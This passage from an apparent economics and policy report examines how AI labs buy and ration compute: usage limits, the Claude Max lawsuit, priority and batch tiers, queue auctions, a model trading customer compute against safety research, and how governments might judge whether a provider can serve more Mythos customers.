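The lab does best on average by ordering 10 units. If demand reaches 20, the lab has to turn half of it away. Ordering 20 would avoid that, but a lab with $8 billion in the bank would go bankrupt if demand were only 5. Ordering 5 is safe in the short run, but the lab turns customers away two times out of three. The table leaves out the lasting damage when those customers stay with a competitor.

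More generally, another unit is worth ordering as long as

probability that customers use it > cost ÷ revenue.

If a block of capacity costs $1 billion and would bring in $2 billion when used, the lab should stop ordering once the probability that it will be needed falls to a half. A lab that follows this rule well can still expect to run short up to half the time. The shortage in spring 2026, when demand grew far faster than Anthropic had planned, is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, since a sensible order could also fall short in a year of unusually strong demand.

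Over-ordering is less risky for a lab if its researchers can use the idle chips. Suppose they value each unused unit at $0.6 billion. Ordering 20 units then loses only $1 billion in the worst case and becomes the best choice, earning an average profit of $8.3 billion, compared with $7.7 billion for ordering 10. Frontier labs have plenty of research waiting for chips, so they should buy more than a company that only sells inference. The difficulty is taking the chips back from the researchers later, when demand is high.

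Renting at short notice helps a lab that has ordered too little. If the lab orders 10 units, demand turns out to be 20 and it can rent the other 10 for $1.5 billion each, it makes $15 billion instead of $10 billion and turns nobody away. Anthropic did something like this in the third quarter. It is also trying to postpone part of the decision through Anthropic Direct, its programme for leasing chips in dedicated data centres. It secures the buildings early but puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain".

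Over-ordering is a real danger, but Anthropic could have survived a moderately excessive order. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it expected to pay on its commitments over the next year. The payments due by 2030 are a bigger concern, and some of Anthropic's partners want protection against its failure. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, according to Dina.

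### Whether simultaneous cuts point to investors

Kent Beck, a programmer who writes about working with AI coding tools, offers a different explanation in *Starving Genies*. Beck notes that several AI companies cut their usage limits at the same time, and argues that a chip shortage can't be the reason, because Google and Amazon make their own chips and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement. Nor can data centres or power, because companies build in different places and would run out at different times. Serving customers is expensive, but Beck argues that investors will cover the cost. Beck concludes that the companies all have investors who want to see a path to profit, and that tighter limits are a way to show them one.

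It is doubtful that the labs changed their limits together in 2026. When Anthropic tightened its limits in the spring, OpenAI promised to loosen its own. OpenAI then tightened them in August, three months after Anthropic had relaxed its limits. Companies did ration at overlapping times, but they look more like they ran short and recovered on their own schedules, which is what Beck says a physical shortage would look like.

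Even if the labs had made their cuts at the same time, a hardware shortage could explain them. A company that designs its own chips still depends on a few factories and memory makers that also supply its competitors. Demand can also rise for all the labs at once, as it did when coding agents became popular. Epoch AI attributes the tight supply and a roughly 30% increase in GPU rental prices in 2026 largely to the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. That kind of increase affects every lab that rents GPUs.

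Anthropic's third quarter is a harder test of Beck's argument. The company was about to go public, so it had a strong reason to show investors a profit. It could have tightened limits and skipped the expensive short-term compute. Instead it bought the compute and reported an operating loss a week after publishing its prospectus. Anthropic may have thought investors cared more about growth than profit, but then their influence would have pushed it towards looser limits.

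A reader commenting below Beck's article offered evidence for a hardware shortage, saying that long agent sessions had suffered more than single answers. This is weak evidence, because long sessions use the most capacity and also lose the most money on a flat monthly fee. Beck's explanation works best for flat-fee plans, and it is consistent with limits pushing programmers towards paying by the token. But, like cost control, it can't explain limits that apply only on weekday mornings.

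### Customers or research

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can serve more customers by doing less research. If paying customers use 27% of Anthropic's compute, giving them a quarter more would take about 7% of the total, or roughly a tenth of what goes to everything else. Anthropic seems instead to have given paying customers a smaller share. Gan estimates that they used at most 38% of its compute in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, when subscribers were running into tighter limits.

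The cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, by Kahn's figures, but its share of spending fell because spending on everything else rose faster. This is the strongest evidence that the spring shortage was partly a choice. Anthropic had the chips to serve more customers but used them to develop models, which may well have been the better investment for a company that loses business when a competitor's model is better.

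Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled this choice. A lab divides its compute between serving customers, capability research, which produces stronger AI models, and safety research. A regulator wants more compute for safety and asks whether to take it from customers or capability research. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At the start, the lab uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

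The value that customers get at a given moment is

value = e^(–rt) × √(quality × min(i, ī) × K),

where K is the lab's total compute, i the share assigned to customers and ī the cap, meaning the largest share that can serve them. Quality rises tenfold over the period as the models improve, and the first factor discounts later services by 3% a year. Because of the square root, customers need four times the compute to get twice the value. An extra chip is therefore worth more to them when they have few.

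Research also has diminishing returns. Its speed grows with the square root of the compute it uses, so a lab that halves the share of its compute that goes to research finishes after about 22 months instead of 18.

The result depends mainly on the cap. When the takeoff period ends, capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers can use all of them, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, and anything that slows research makes them wait longer for that jump. If the cap stays at 45%, they lose little by waiting. Gan measures the loss in units of an index of customer services:

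| Where one percentage point of compute for safety comes from | Services lost | Cut in danger per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can later use all its chips | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if they can use none of them | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from research reduces the accumulated risk of losing control of AI by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress gives safety work more time. Taking it from customers still sacrifices less, but only if customers will eventually get more than 63.5% of all compute.

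The starting shares also matter. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute at the start, it is the better source of extra safety compute, whatever the cap. Anthropic's 73% exceeds this, and Gan concludes that on those accounts the extra compute should come from capability work. The conclusion is fragile because the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

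Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to an ordinary shortage. It has no prices, so a lab can't ration by charging more. It also has no busy hours. Customers in the model lose value smoothly as their share of compute falls, while real customers might notice a shortage only at peak times, such as a weekday morning. The model also assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the lab divides its chips. The timeline and the level of risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as consequences of those judgments rather than as estimates. Finally, the model assumes that value to customers rises with the square root of their compute. If it rises with the fourth root instead, research should give up compute even if customers can later use all its chips. If it rises with the three-quarters power, customers should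 give up compute even if they can later use none of research's chips.

The two square roots are still useful for a rough calculation. If Anthropic uses 27% of its compute for customers, 5% for safety and 68% for capability research, moving five percentage points from research to customers would raise the value of current services by about 9% and slow research by about 4%. With Gan's starting shares, both changes would be about 5%. A lab that already puts most of its compute into research can therefore help its customers without slowing its research much, at least in the short run, though those customers will eventually wait longer for better models.

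Real chips probably fall between Gan's two cases. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use, but also warns that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. The pool is probably flexible enough for small transfers between uses, but less so for moving half the chips.

### Whether a delayed training run can help customers

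On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is a large research job and the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and did not give serving customers as a reason.

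If the delayed run needed 10% of Anthropic's compute and all of that compute went to paying customers instead, their capacity would rise by more than a third. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not change the availability of current models.

Other research is the most likely obstacle to serving more customers with the chips freed by the pretraining pause, and those chips may never have been idle. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic did not stop research and development, and estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished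 pretraining other models and would use the time and compute for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves.

The hardware is a smaller obstacle. Loading a model onto new chips takes minutes, and Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to distribute work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Some training clusters may still suit customer use poorly. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff, including some who work on inference, to safety projects, which leaves fewer people to adapt those clusters.

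Anthropic can't use chips that are free for only six weeks to back a yearly contract for reserved capacity, but it could relax its peak-hour limits or run a backlog of batch jobs. If new chips arrive by January, it could keep the extra customers. The delay would help organisations waiting for Mythos the least, because Anthropic says it restricts that model to prevent misuse, and extra chips don't reduce that risk.

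## Who is served first when demand exceeds capacity

When requests arrive faster than a lab's chips can process them, some customers have to wait, and the lab's allocation rule determines which ones. Most of AI providers' published rules favour customers who pay more, pay in advance or use the service steadily. Anthropic chooses Mythos customers by their intended use, but it has published no rule for whose requests go first once customers have access.

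| Rule | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rate limits | Light users, because one heavy customer can't crowd them out | Customers with large, sudden jobs |
| Lower limits at peak hours | Anyone who can work at other times | People tied to office hours |
| Higher prices for everyone | The provider, and customers with urgent work and money | Customers with urgent work and little money |
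| Priority and batch tiers | Those who can pay extra, and those who can wait | Customers paying the standard price at busy times |
| Reserved capacity | Large customers with steady demand | Everyone who shares the remaining chips |
| Closing to new customers | Existing customers, even those who use little | Newcomers, however urgent their work |
| Choosing by purpose | Organisations whose work the chooser values | Organisations that nobody thinks to invite |

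### Rate limits and peak-hour limits

Anthropic says its API limits are partly meant to "ensure fair distribution of resources among users". Organisations in the same usage tier get the same standard limits. A customer on the Start tier can generate up to 100,000 output tokens a minute with the Fable models and spend up to $500 a month, while one on the Scale tier can generate up to 800,000 tokens a minute and spend up to $200,000 a month. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically from an organisation's usage history and account standing, so a new customer generally starts with lower limits.

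For a small organisation, the spending cap may matter more than the speed. At Mythos 5's prices, with cached text at a tenth of the input price, the overnight codebase scan described earlier would cost about $120, so a customer with a $500 monthly cap could run four. Mythos has a separate rate limit from Fable's, and Anthropic may agree different spending terms with the organisations it invites.

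Customers with the same token limit can also use different shares of the fleet. Anthropic doesn't count cached input towards the limit, so an agent that gets 95.7% of its input from cache, as in the TraceLab logs, can send about 23 times as much text as a customer who sends only new text. The cached text still uses memory and chip time.

Peak-hour limits save capacity when the fleet is fullest. In the spring, Anthropic restricted use from 8am to 2pm Eastern time. A programmer in New York lost part of the working day, even for urgent tasks, while one in Tokyo would hardly have noticed, because the restricted hours there were 9pm to 3am.

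Weekly limits mainly affect people who use the service around the clock. When Anthropic introduced them in 2025, it expected them to apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025). One user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage", and nearly all other subscribers gain from a cap on such heavy use. But a weekly cap controls costs more than it relieves the busiest hour, because it also restricts use at night, when chips would otherwise be idle.

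### The Claude Max lawsuit

The weekly limits led to a lawsuit over what Anthropic had sold. Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, D.C., filed *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) in a California federal court in June. It concerns two subscriptions, Max 5x at $100 a month and Max 20x at $200, which Anthropic advertised as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan at about $20. Those multiples apply to each five-hour session, but the weekly limits rise by much less on the more expensive plans. The weekly limits came a few months after the Max plans went on sale, according to Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*.

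| Plan | Price compared with Pro | Use per session | Use per week, by the plaintiffs' estimate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max 5x | 5 times | 5 times | 3.5 times |
| Max 20x | 10 times | 20 times | 6 times |

If the estimate is right, someone who works in occasional bursts gets good value from Max 20x, while someone who uses the full weekly allowance gets less usage per dollar than on Pro. Upgrading from Max 5x to Max 20x doubles the price and adds only about 70% to the weekly allowance.

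*Anthropic reportedly must face claims its Claude Max ads misled users* (Constantin, 2026), citing Courthouse News, reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let key parts of the case go ahead on 6 November. Anthropic argued that the multiples referred to each session, as one of its help pages explained. Tse noted that this explanation was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages, and found that people who pay monthly could reasonably expect the multiple to apply to the month. Kahn and a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, can pursue claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, and Smith can also pursue one under a state consumer law.

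Tse dismissed claims under two other California laws, on unfair business practices and false advertising, and rejected the claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. At this stage, the judge was deciding only whether the claims were plausible enough to continue. So far, the case has threatened how a lab advertises its limits more than its freedom to change them.

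Google has a similar problem. In a thread on its developer forum, *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, Ultra subscribers reported that Google had replaced that phrase with "Highest weekly rate limits" after they complained about waiting days for their allowance to refresh.

### Paying to go first

A provider can raise the price for everyone until demand fits its capacity. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) reports that Google's prices for Gemini 4 Argon were due to double on 1 December. The increase is weak evidence of a shortage, because the lower prices were temporary from the start. Under a general increase, customers who use a model at quiet times pay as much as those who use it at the peak.

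Service tiers let customers pay more for faster service or less for slower service. On 31 October 2026, Zhu compared the prices of these tiers on one large marketplace with the standard price of the same model from the same provider. The median price was 2.00 times the standard price for priority service and 0.50 times for both batch service and flex, a slower service that may reject requests at busy times.

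The terms in the following table come mainly from OpenAI's *Fast mode* and *Flex processing*, Google's *Priority inference*, AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* and Anthropic's *Service tiers*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business.

| Provider | Faster service | Cheaper service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 2.5 times the speed, at double the price for GPT-5.6 Sol | Flex at batch prices; OpenAI may refuse requests, without charge |
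| Google | 75–100% extra; ahead of standard and flex requests | Flex at half price, in 1–15 minutes; batch at half price, in up to 24 hours |
| AWS | A premium; ahead of standard and flex requests | Flex at a discount, with longer processing times |
| Anthropic | Only for customers with existing commitments | Batch at half price |

The cheaper tiers are less suited to agents, because an agent's next call usually depends on the answer to the last one. At Google's flex target of 1 to 15 minutes per call, the overnight scan's 1,000 calls, made one after another, would take between 17 hours and 10 days. Batch service would be worse, since each call could take a day. The discount is more useful for independent questions that can be answered in any order.

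Customers can also lose priority in an emergency. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says the company may move requests to standard service, at the standard price, if Fast mode is running poorly and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. The guideline for customers above 1 million input tokens a minute is to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A security team that followed it would need about an hour and a half to increase its use tenfold. The limit protects other priority customers from sudden surges, but a team that has just discovered an intrusion is likely to need a rapid increase.

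Priority service does not always come with a promised speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime commitment for every model, but a speed commitment only for GPT-5.6 and older models. Google limits priority use to 0.3 times a customer's standard rate limit by default. When its service is congested, it handles anything above that limit as standard traffic.

Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, and the tier does not cover Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. An agency worried about slow service on Mythos would therefore have needed a separate agreement to get priority.

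### Reserving capacity and closing the door

OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers capacity that is "available even during periods of peak demand". It is for enterprise customers, who reserve a dollar amount of use per minute on one model. A reservation of $2 a minute covers up to $86,400 of use in 30 days at list prices. A company that used it only eight hours each weekday would get about a quarter of that, so reservations suit customers whose work runs day and night.

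Minimum reservation sizes also exclude small organisations. AWS requires customers to reserve at least 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens a minute. Used fully for a month, that would be enough for more than 2,000 of the overnight scans, when a small water company might need one or two.

In May 2026 OpenAI began selling much longer reservations, called Guaranteed Capacity. Quartz (2026) reports that customers commit for one to three years, that longer commitments get bigger discounts, and that the offer lasts until the current allocation sells out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep enough capacity for its own products, including ChatGPT and Codex. TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* adds that eligible companies can request a billion tokens a minute or more. A billion tokens a minute is about 7% of what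 OpenAI's entire API was handling at the end of March.

When a provider reserves chips for one customer, the others have fewer to share. If existing customers use 75% of a fleet at peak and the provider reserves 20% of the fleet for a new customer, the existing customers will use about 94% of the remaining chips at peak.

Closing to new customers is simpler. GitHub did this with Copilot in April, and the White House's objection to the Mythos expansion would have had the same effect. Closing favours existing customers, even those who hardly use the service. A less drastic option was to admit the 70 new organisations but serve their requests after those of the first 50 at busy times. The government's service would then have slowed much less, and the new organisations could have used the remaining capacity.

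### Why half price is wrong on a full fleet

Zhu uses a simple model of demand to explain why half price is about right when chips are idle and too low when they are not. Let π be the standard price of a token, p the discounted price for work that can wait, and c the cost of the capacity it uses. Suppose the values that buyers put on a discounted token are spread evenly between zero and π. At price p, a fraction 1 − p ÷ π of them will buy, so the provider's profit per potential token is

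(p − c) × (1 − p ÷ π),

which is highest when

p = (π + c) ÷ 2.

When chips are idle, serving work that can wait costs little more than the electricity, so the best discounted price is close to half the standard price. When the fleet is full, the cost also includes what the same chips could have earned from other work, which is $1.51 per accelerator-hour in the busiest hour on Zhu's simulated fleet. A replica of the large model occupies eight accelerators and produces about 20 million tokens an hour of work that can wait, so the cost is about $0.60 per million tokens. With a standard price of $3.00 per million tokens, the best discounted price is $1.80, or 60% of that.

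A provider that still charges $1.50 loses 30 cents on every million tokens it sells. It also has more buyers than it can serve, so it must use rate limits to turn some away, possibly including those with the most valuable work. When chips are idle, a small pricing error barely reduces profit, because the change in sales nearly makes up for it. Over a simulated day, charging a fixed half price loses 1.8% of the possible profit from discounted work, and the entire loss occurs in the four busiest hours.

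A surge in demand for one model should raise the discounted prices of the others too. When Zhu increased demand for the large model by half at the busiest hour, the best discounted prices of the small and medium models rose by 31%, because all three shared the same chips. Customers who can wait can avoid much of the increase. In another example, with unusually high demand for discounted work, the medium model's peak price was 78% of the standard price for work due within 15 minutes, but only 53% for work due within four hours.

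Zhu then simulated a week on 512 accelerators serving three models, repeating the simulation with 20 random patterns of demand. The baseline was a strong version of current practice, with a fixed half price, a sensible rate limit and a fixed number of accelerators for each model. The new system, which revised prices and moved accelerators between models every 15 minutes, raised profit by 7.4%, from $344,100 to $369,800.

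Pricing accounted for less than half of that gain. Changing prices alone raised profit by 2.7%, while moving accelerators alone raised it by 5.2%. The week included two emergencies, a surge after a model launch and a two-hour power restriction. On the five ordinary days, the full system raised profit by only 2.5%, and better pricing alone could achieve nearly all of that. About half of the week's total gain came from avoiding penalties for failing to serve customers at the promised speed, and Zhu had set those penalties at five times the price of each lost token. The gain would be smaller for a lab that loses less goodwill when its service is slow.

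Buyers of discounted work were better off as a group, though those who needed it in a busy hour paid more. They got about 6% more work done, and the value they received beyond what they paid rose by 6.5%, but their average wait increased from 11 minutes to 15.

The exact half-price result depends on the assumed spread of buyers' values and on the provider having no competitors for its spare capacity. Zhu finds that in a competitive market the provider would ask only c, which is close to the cost of electricity when chips are idle. The usual 50% discount may therefore be too small at night as well as too large at the peak.

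### An auction for places in the queue

Two or three tiers are a crude way to sort thousands of requests. In September 2026, Harris and colleagues proposed an auction in which customers bid for each request's place in the queue. A bid is the amount a customer would pay to move a request from last place to first. The value of a request's place is its bid multiplied by the fraction of other requests behind it, so first place is worth the full bid and last place is worth nothing. The auction is designed to maximize the total value across all requests.

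The auction groups requests that begin with the same text, because they can share a cache only if the replica processes them close together. Sorting all requests by bid alone could separate them and waste chip time. The auction puts the group with the highest average bid first and sorts by bid within each group.

Suppose a bank and a volunteer maintainer are scanning the same open-source library, so their requests begin with the same long text. The bank bids $6 and the maintainer $1. A software company with an unrelated request bids $4. The two library requests average $3.50, so the company goes first, then the bank, then the maintainer.

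| Order | Company's value | Bank's value | Maintainer's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, bank, maintainer (the auction) | $4 | $3 | $0 | $7 |
| Bank, maintainer, company | $0 | $6 | $0.50 | $6.50 |
| Bank, company, maintainer (by bid alone) | $2 | $6 | $0 | $8 |

Sorting by bid alone gives the highest total in theory, but it separates the two library requests. If the replica has to discard their shared text to make room for the company's request, it must process that text again for the maintainer.

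Each customer then pays the amount by which its bid reduces the value the others receive. Without the company's bid, the bank and the maintainer would each have moved up one place and received $6.50 of value between them. They actually receive $3, so the company pays $3.50. The bank pays $0.50 because the maintainer would have been second instead of last without the bank's bid. The maintainer pays nothing because its bid delays nobody.

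These payments remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the bank bid $8, the library group's average would rise to $4.50 and the bank would go first. That place would be worth $3 more to the bank, but its payment would rise by $3.50, from $0.50 to $4.

Harris and colleagues tested the design on one H100 with 1,024 waiting requests and invented bids. With independent bids, the total value to customers was 12–18.6% higher than under an ordering that kept related requests together but ignored bids. With related bids, the gain could reach 100%. The share of text that the chip could reuse and the average wait for the first token hardly changed.

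Sorting by bid alone made the average wait up to 12 times as long with long documents and 2.4 times as long with recorded agent sessions. The auction still achieved about 80% of the total value of sorting by bid, in a measure that counts only places in the queue and not the longer waits.

The auction's benefit depends on a long queue. When the system sorted only 32 requests at a time, the auction beat ignoring bids by about 1%. A large fleet seldom has a long queue until it is nearly full, so an auction would do little for most of the day. It also adds no capacity, so moving one request forward delays another.

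### When price is a poor guide to public value

The auction in the example worked as designed, but it put the maintainer last because the maintainer bid only what an early answer was worth to one volunteer. Suppose hospitals and water companies also use the library, and finding a flaw in it sooner is worth $100 to all its users together. Serving the maintainer first, then the bank and then the company would be worth $103, compared with $7 for the auction's order.

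A hospital might know that a fast answer is worth a great deal and still lack the money to bid for it. Harris and colleagues designed an automated bidder that keeps customers within their budgets by lowering all their bids when they spend too fast. A hospital that values a request at $10 but can afford to bid only 30% of its value would bid $3 and lose to a company that values its own request at $4. In the study's simulations, such bidding reduced total value by about 10% on average. The loss could be larger if budgets were more unequal.

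Defenders of pricing can reply that much publicly valuable work isn't urgent. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, offers its users OpenAI's flex tier for work that can wait, and warns them that OpenAI may decline requests when it is busy. A small utility might also be happy to wait a week for its first security scan if it got the scan at half price. This argument holds for routine work, but not for a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack.

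They can also reply that a lab can keep prices and help the customers that prices would exclude, for example by giving them credits. If the maintainer bid $10 in credit, it would go first and pay $4 of it. Customers with credits still decide which of their requests are urgent. But if they can't spend the credits on anything else, they have less reason to save them and may use them up on minor tasks before an emergency.

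Quotas guarantee each organisation a certain amount of use and are easier to plan around. But a monthly quota doesn't guarantee fast answers, and an organisation could use it up in a day during a serious incident.

A reserved share protects speed better. Suppose a lab sets aside 5% of its fleet for hospitals, utilities and maintainers, and its other customers use 80% of the whole fleet at peak. Those other customers would be using 84% of the remaining chips, which in a large fleet would hardly change their waits. The lab could run work that it can pause at any moment on the reserved chips, so little capacity would be wasted. The reserved share could still fill up if all its users scanned for a newly disclosed flaw at once.

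Someone has to decide who qualifies for any of these. Anthropic has already done this for Mythos by choosing organisations for defensive work. That addresses the worst problem with allocating access by price, which is that a small utility might never get it. But if a bank's routine scan and a hospital's emergency have equal priority, the hospital can still have to wait for the bank. Anthropic could give each organisation a few emergency passes a year and check afterwards how it used them. The hospital could then go first without outbidding the bank, and no organisation could treat all its work as urgent.

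## How governments can judge whether a provider can support an expansion

US officials have not published a method for judging whether Anthropic could serve 70 more Mythos customers. According to The Decoder, the reasoning reported in April 2026 was mainly that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. That may well have been true, but it leaves out how many chips Mythos had and how busy they were.

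Officials could have begun checking without Anthropic's help, because the NSA was already a customer and could have recorded how fast its answers arrived at different hours. In the earlier example, the speed at which each user received text fell from 42 tokens per second when the fleet was 40% full to 34 when it was 80% full. If the NSA's answers had come nearly as fast at noon as at 3 a.m., the chips serving it were probably far from full. The check would not work for a customer with priority, whose speed shows little about everyone else's. But officials were worried about the government's own service, so it would have been a reasonable place to start.

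### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the closest thing to a later procedure. It gave officials a formal role in choosing who gets early access to the most capable models, but it contains no test of whether a developer has enough chips to serve those models.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A participating developer gives the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and works with officials to select those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

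Section 2(c) of the order could also greatly increase demand. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to make it easier for federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples of such operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, of which there are thousands. Section 2(d) could save some capacity by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate scans for software flaws. For example, 40 organisations that depend on the same open-source library could share one scan instead of each running their own.

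The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still treated the framework's scope as an open question.

The framework's contents are known only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, and that during the 30-day review developers must store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who uses it. The article doesn't mention any requirements for serving capacity. If the framework does include a capacity test, companies may struggle to follow it, because the White House did not let people at an August meeting scan or photograph the document. A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework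 lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that sources still didn't know who would review the models.

### Capacity rules from other fields

Regulators and government buyers have long had to judge whether computer systems can handle peak demand. Their rules contain much of what an assessor of Mythos would need, although they were not written for AI labs.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Control CP-2(2) requires an organisation to plan capacity so that it has enough processing and telecommunications during contingency operations, such as a partial outage. NIST includes this control only in its baseline for high-impact systems. Control SC-6 fits the Mythos dispute better, because it protects the availability of resources by allocating them according to priority, quota or another stated method. But SC-6 is in none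 of NIST's baselines, so an agency that wants it has to add it.

FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, builds its baselines on NIST's and has independent assessors check the evidence. An AI lab must meet CP-2(2) if it offers agencies a service at FedRAMP's High level. If agencies reach the lab's model through a cloud company, that company's approval may cover it instead. FedRAMP does not apply to national security systems, such as those the NSA uses for intelligence work, and a separate government committee sets the rules for those from the same NIST catalogue. In either case, the provider has to plan for its own service, and officials cannot use the controls to turn away its other customers.

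The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is more specific about load. Article 7 requires their systems to have enough capacity "to deal with peak orders, message or transaction volumes", including when firms introduce new technology. Article 9 of the detailed rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, requires firms to identify their capacity needs and monitor their systems to prevent shortages. It also calls for suitable measures for systems that use a lot of resources or take a long time to procure, such as fleets of accelerators, which meet both conditions.

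These duties apply to the financial firm, but they affect an AI lab through its contracts with the firm. If a bank relies on a model for a critical or important function, Article 30(3) requires the contract to include precise performance targets. The supplier must also warn the bank of anything that might materially affect its ability to meet those targets, which could include a large intake of new customers. These requirements might not apply to a bank that used Mythos only for occasional code scans.

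EU regulators can also directly oversee a supplier they designate as critical, and Article 33 requires them to assess the "scalability" of its services. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

The UK's rules for critical third parties apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. A lab might meet that test if most British banks used its model to answer customers, but probably wouldn't if it supplied only a scanning tool to a few security teams. A designated supplier has to manage changes to its service systematically and set a maximum tolerable level of disruption.

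### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act comes closest to what US officials wanted in April. Section 101(a) lets the president require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defence and to perform it ahead of its other contracts. These "rated orders" would have forced some useful disclosure, because the Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR part 700) require a supplier that can't deliver by the requested date to reject that date and say when it could deliver. A supplier that accepts has to reschedule its other customers only if it can't meet the date any other way.

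The act covers services as well as goods, so it probably applies to AI labs, although its use for inference would be new. Its main powers expire periodically unless Congress renews them.

A rated order could have protected the NSA's access without anyone having to judge whether Anthropic had capacity for 70 other organisations. If Anthropic could fill the order and serve all 120, officials would have had no grounds under the rules to object. Using the act to control who else can buy is much harder. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met otherwise without significant dislocation. Officials made no comparable finding about Mythos.

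Section 705 also lets the government demand information it needs to administer the act. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden used the act to make companies report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports show how much compute a company owns, so officials relying on them would have made the same incomplete comparison they made in April.

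### The assessor's questions

Most of an assessment comes down to one inequality. The newcomers fit if

E + N ≤ u × (W − R).

W is the working capacity, the output that Mythos can sustain at the promised speed on chips that are installed, powered and available to it. R is the part of W reserved for particular customers. E is the peak demand of the existing customers who share the rest, N is the new customers' demand in the same hour, and u is the highest utilisation the lab will accept on the shared part.

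Suppose W is 100 units and the first 50 organisations use 40 of them at peak, as in the earlier example. Government agencies account for 8 of the 40, and the lab reserves 12 for them so that their use can grow by half. With a ceiling of 80% on the remaining 88 units, other customers can use 70.4. Existing customers outside government take 32, which leaves 38.4. If each newcomer uses 0.8 units, like the average existing customer, the lab can support 48 of the 70. If each uses half that, it can support all 70 with about 10 units to spare.

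Without the reservation, the same ceiling would admit 50 newcomers of the heavier kind, so guaranteeing the government's service means admitting two fewer in this example. A much bigger reserve would exclude more of them. Refusing all 70 applicants would protect the government's service equally well, but it would also turn away the 48 that the provider could serve.

The table applies the questions to the real expansion.

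| What an assessor would ask | Evidence that would answer it | What is public about April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much working capacity does Mythos have? | Output at a stated speed, on chips already running | Unknown |
| How full is it in the busiest hour? | Hourly utilisation for the past month | Unknown |
| How much is reserved for existing users? | Contract terms | Unknown; Anthropic's Priority Tier did not cover Mythos |
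| How much will the 70 newcomers use? | Measured use by the first 50, including the heaviest | Unknown; members began using it "at large scale" within weeks |
| Can other chips help? | A trial move, and the name of the service that loses them | Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but gives no amount |
| At what load does the service fail? | A load test | No published result |
| How fast will newcomers join? | A dated schedule | No published schedule |
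| What would halt the expansion? | A stopping rule | No published rule |

Anthropic must have had the hourly figures, or could have collected them quickly, and could have shown them to officials in confidence. Alternatively, an independent assessor, like those FedRAMP uses, could have checked the figures and reported only whether the expansion fitted within Anthropic's capacity. That would have kept the size of the fleet secret from competitors while giving officials better evidence than a spokesperson's assurance.

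The assessor should be strict about counting chips that a lab would move from other models. Anthropic could probably have moved some, but a promise to do so gives little assurance if those chips are just as busy on weekday mornings. The lab should be able to show that the transfer works during a busy hour and say whose service it would slow.

### Load tests and admission by stages

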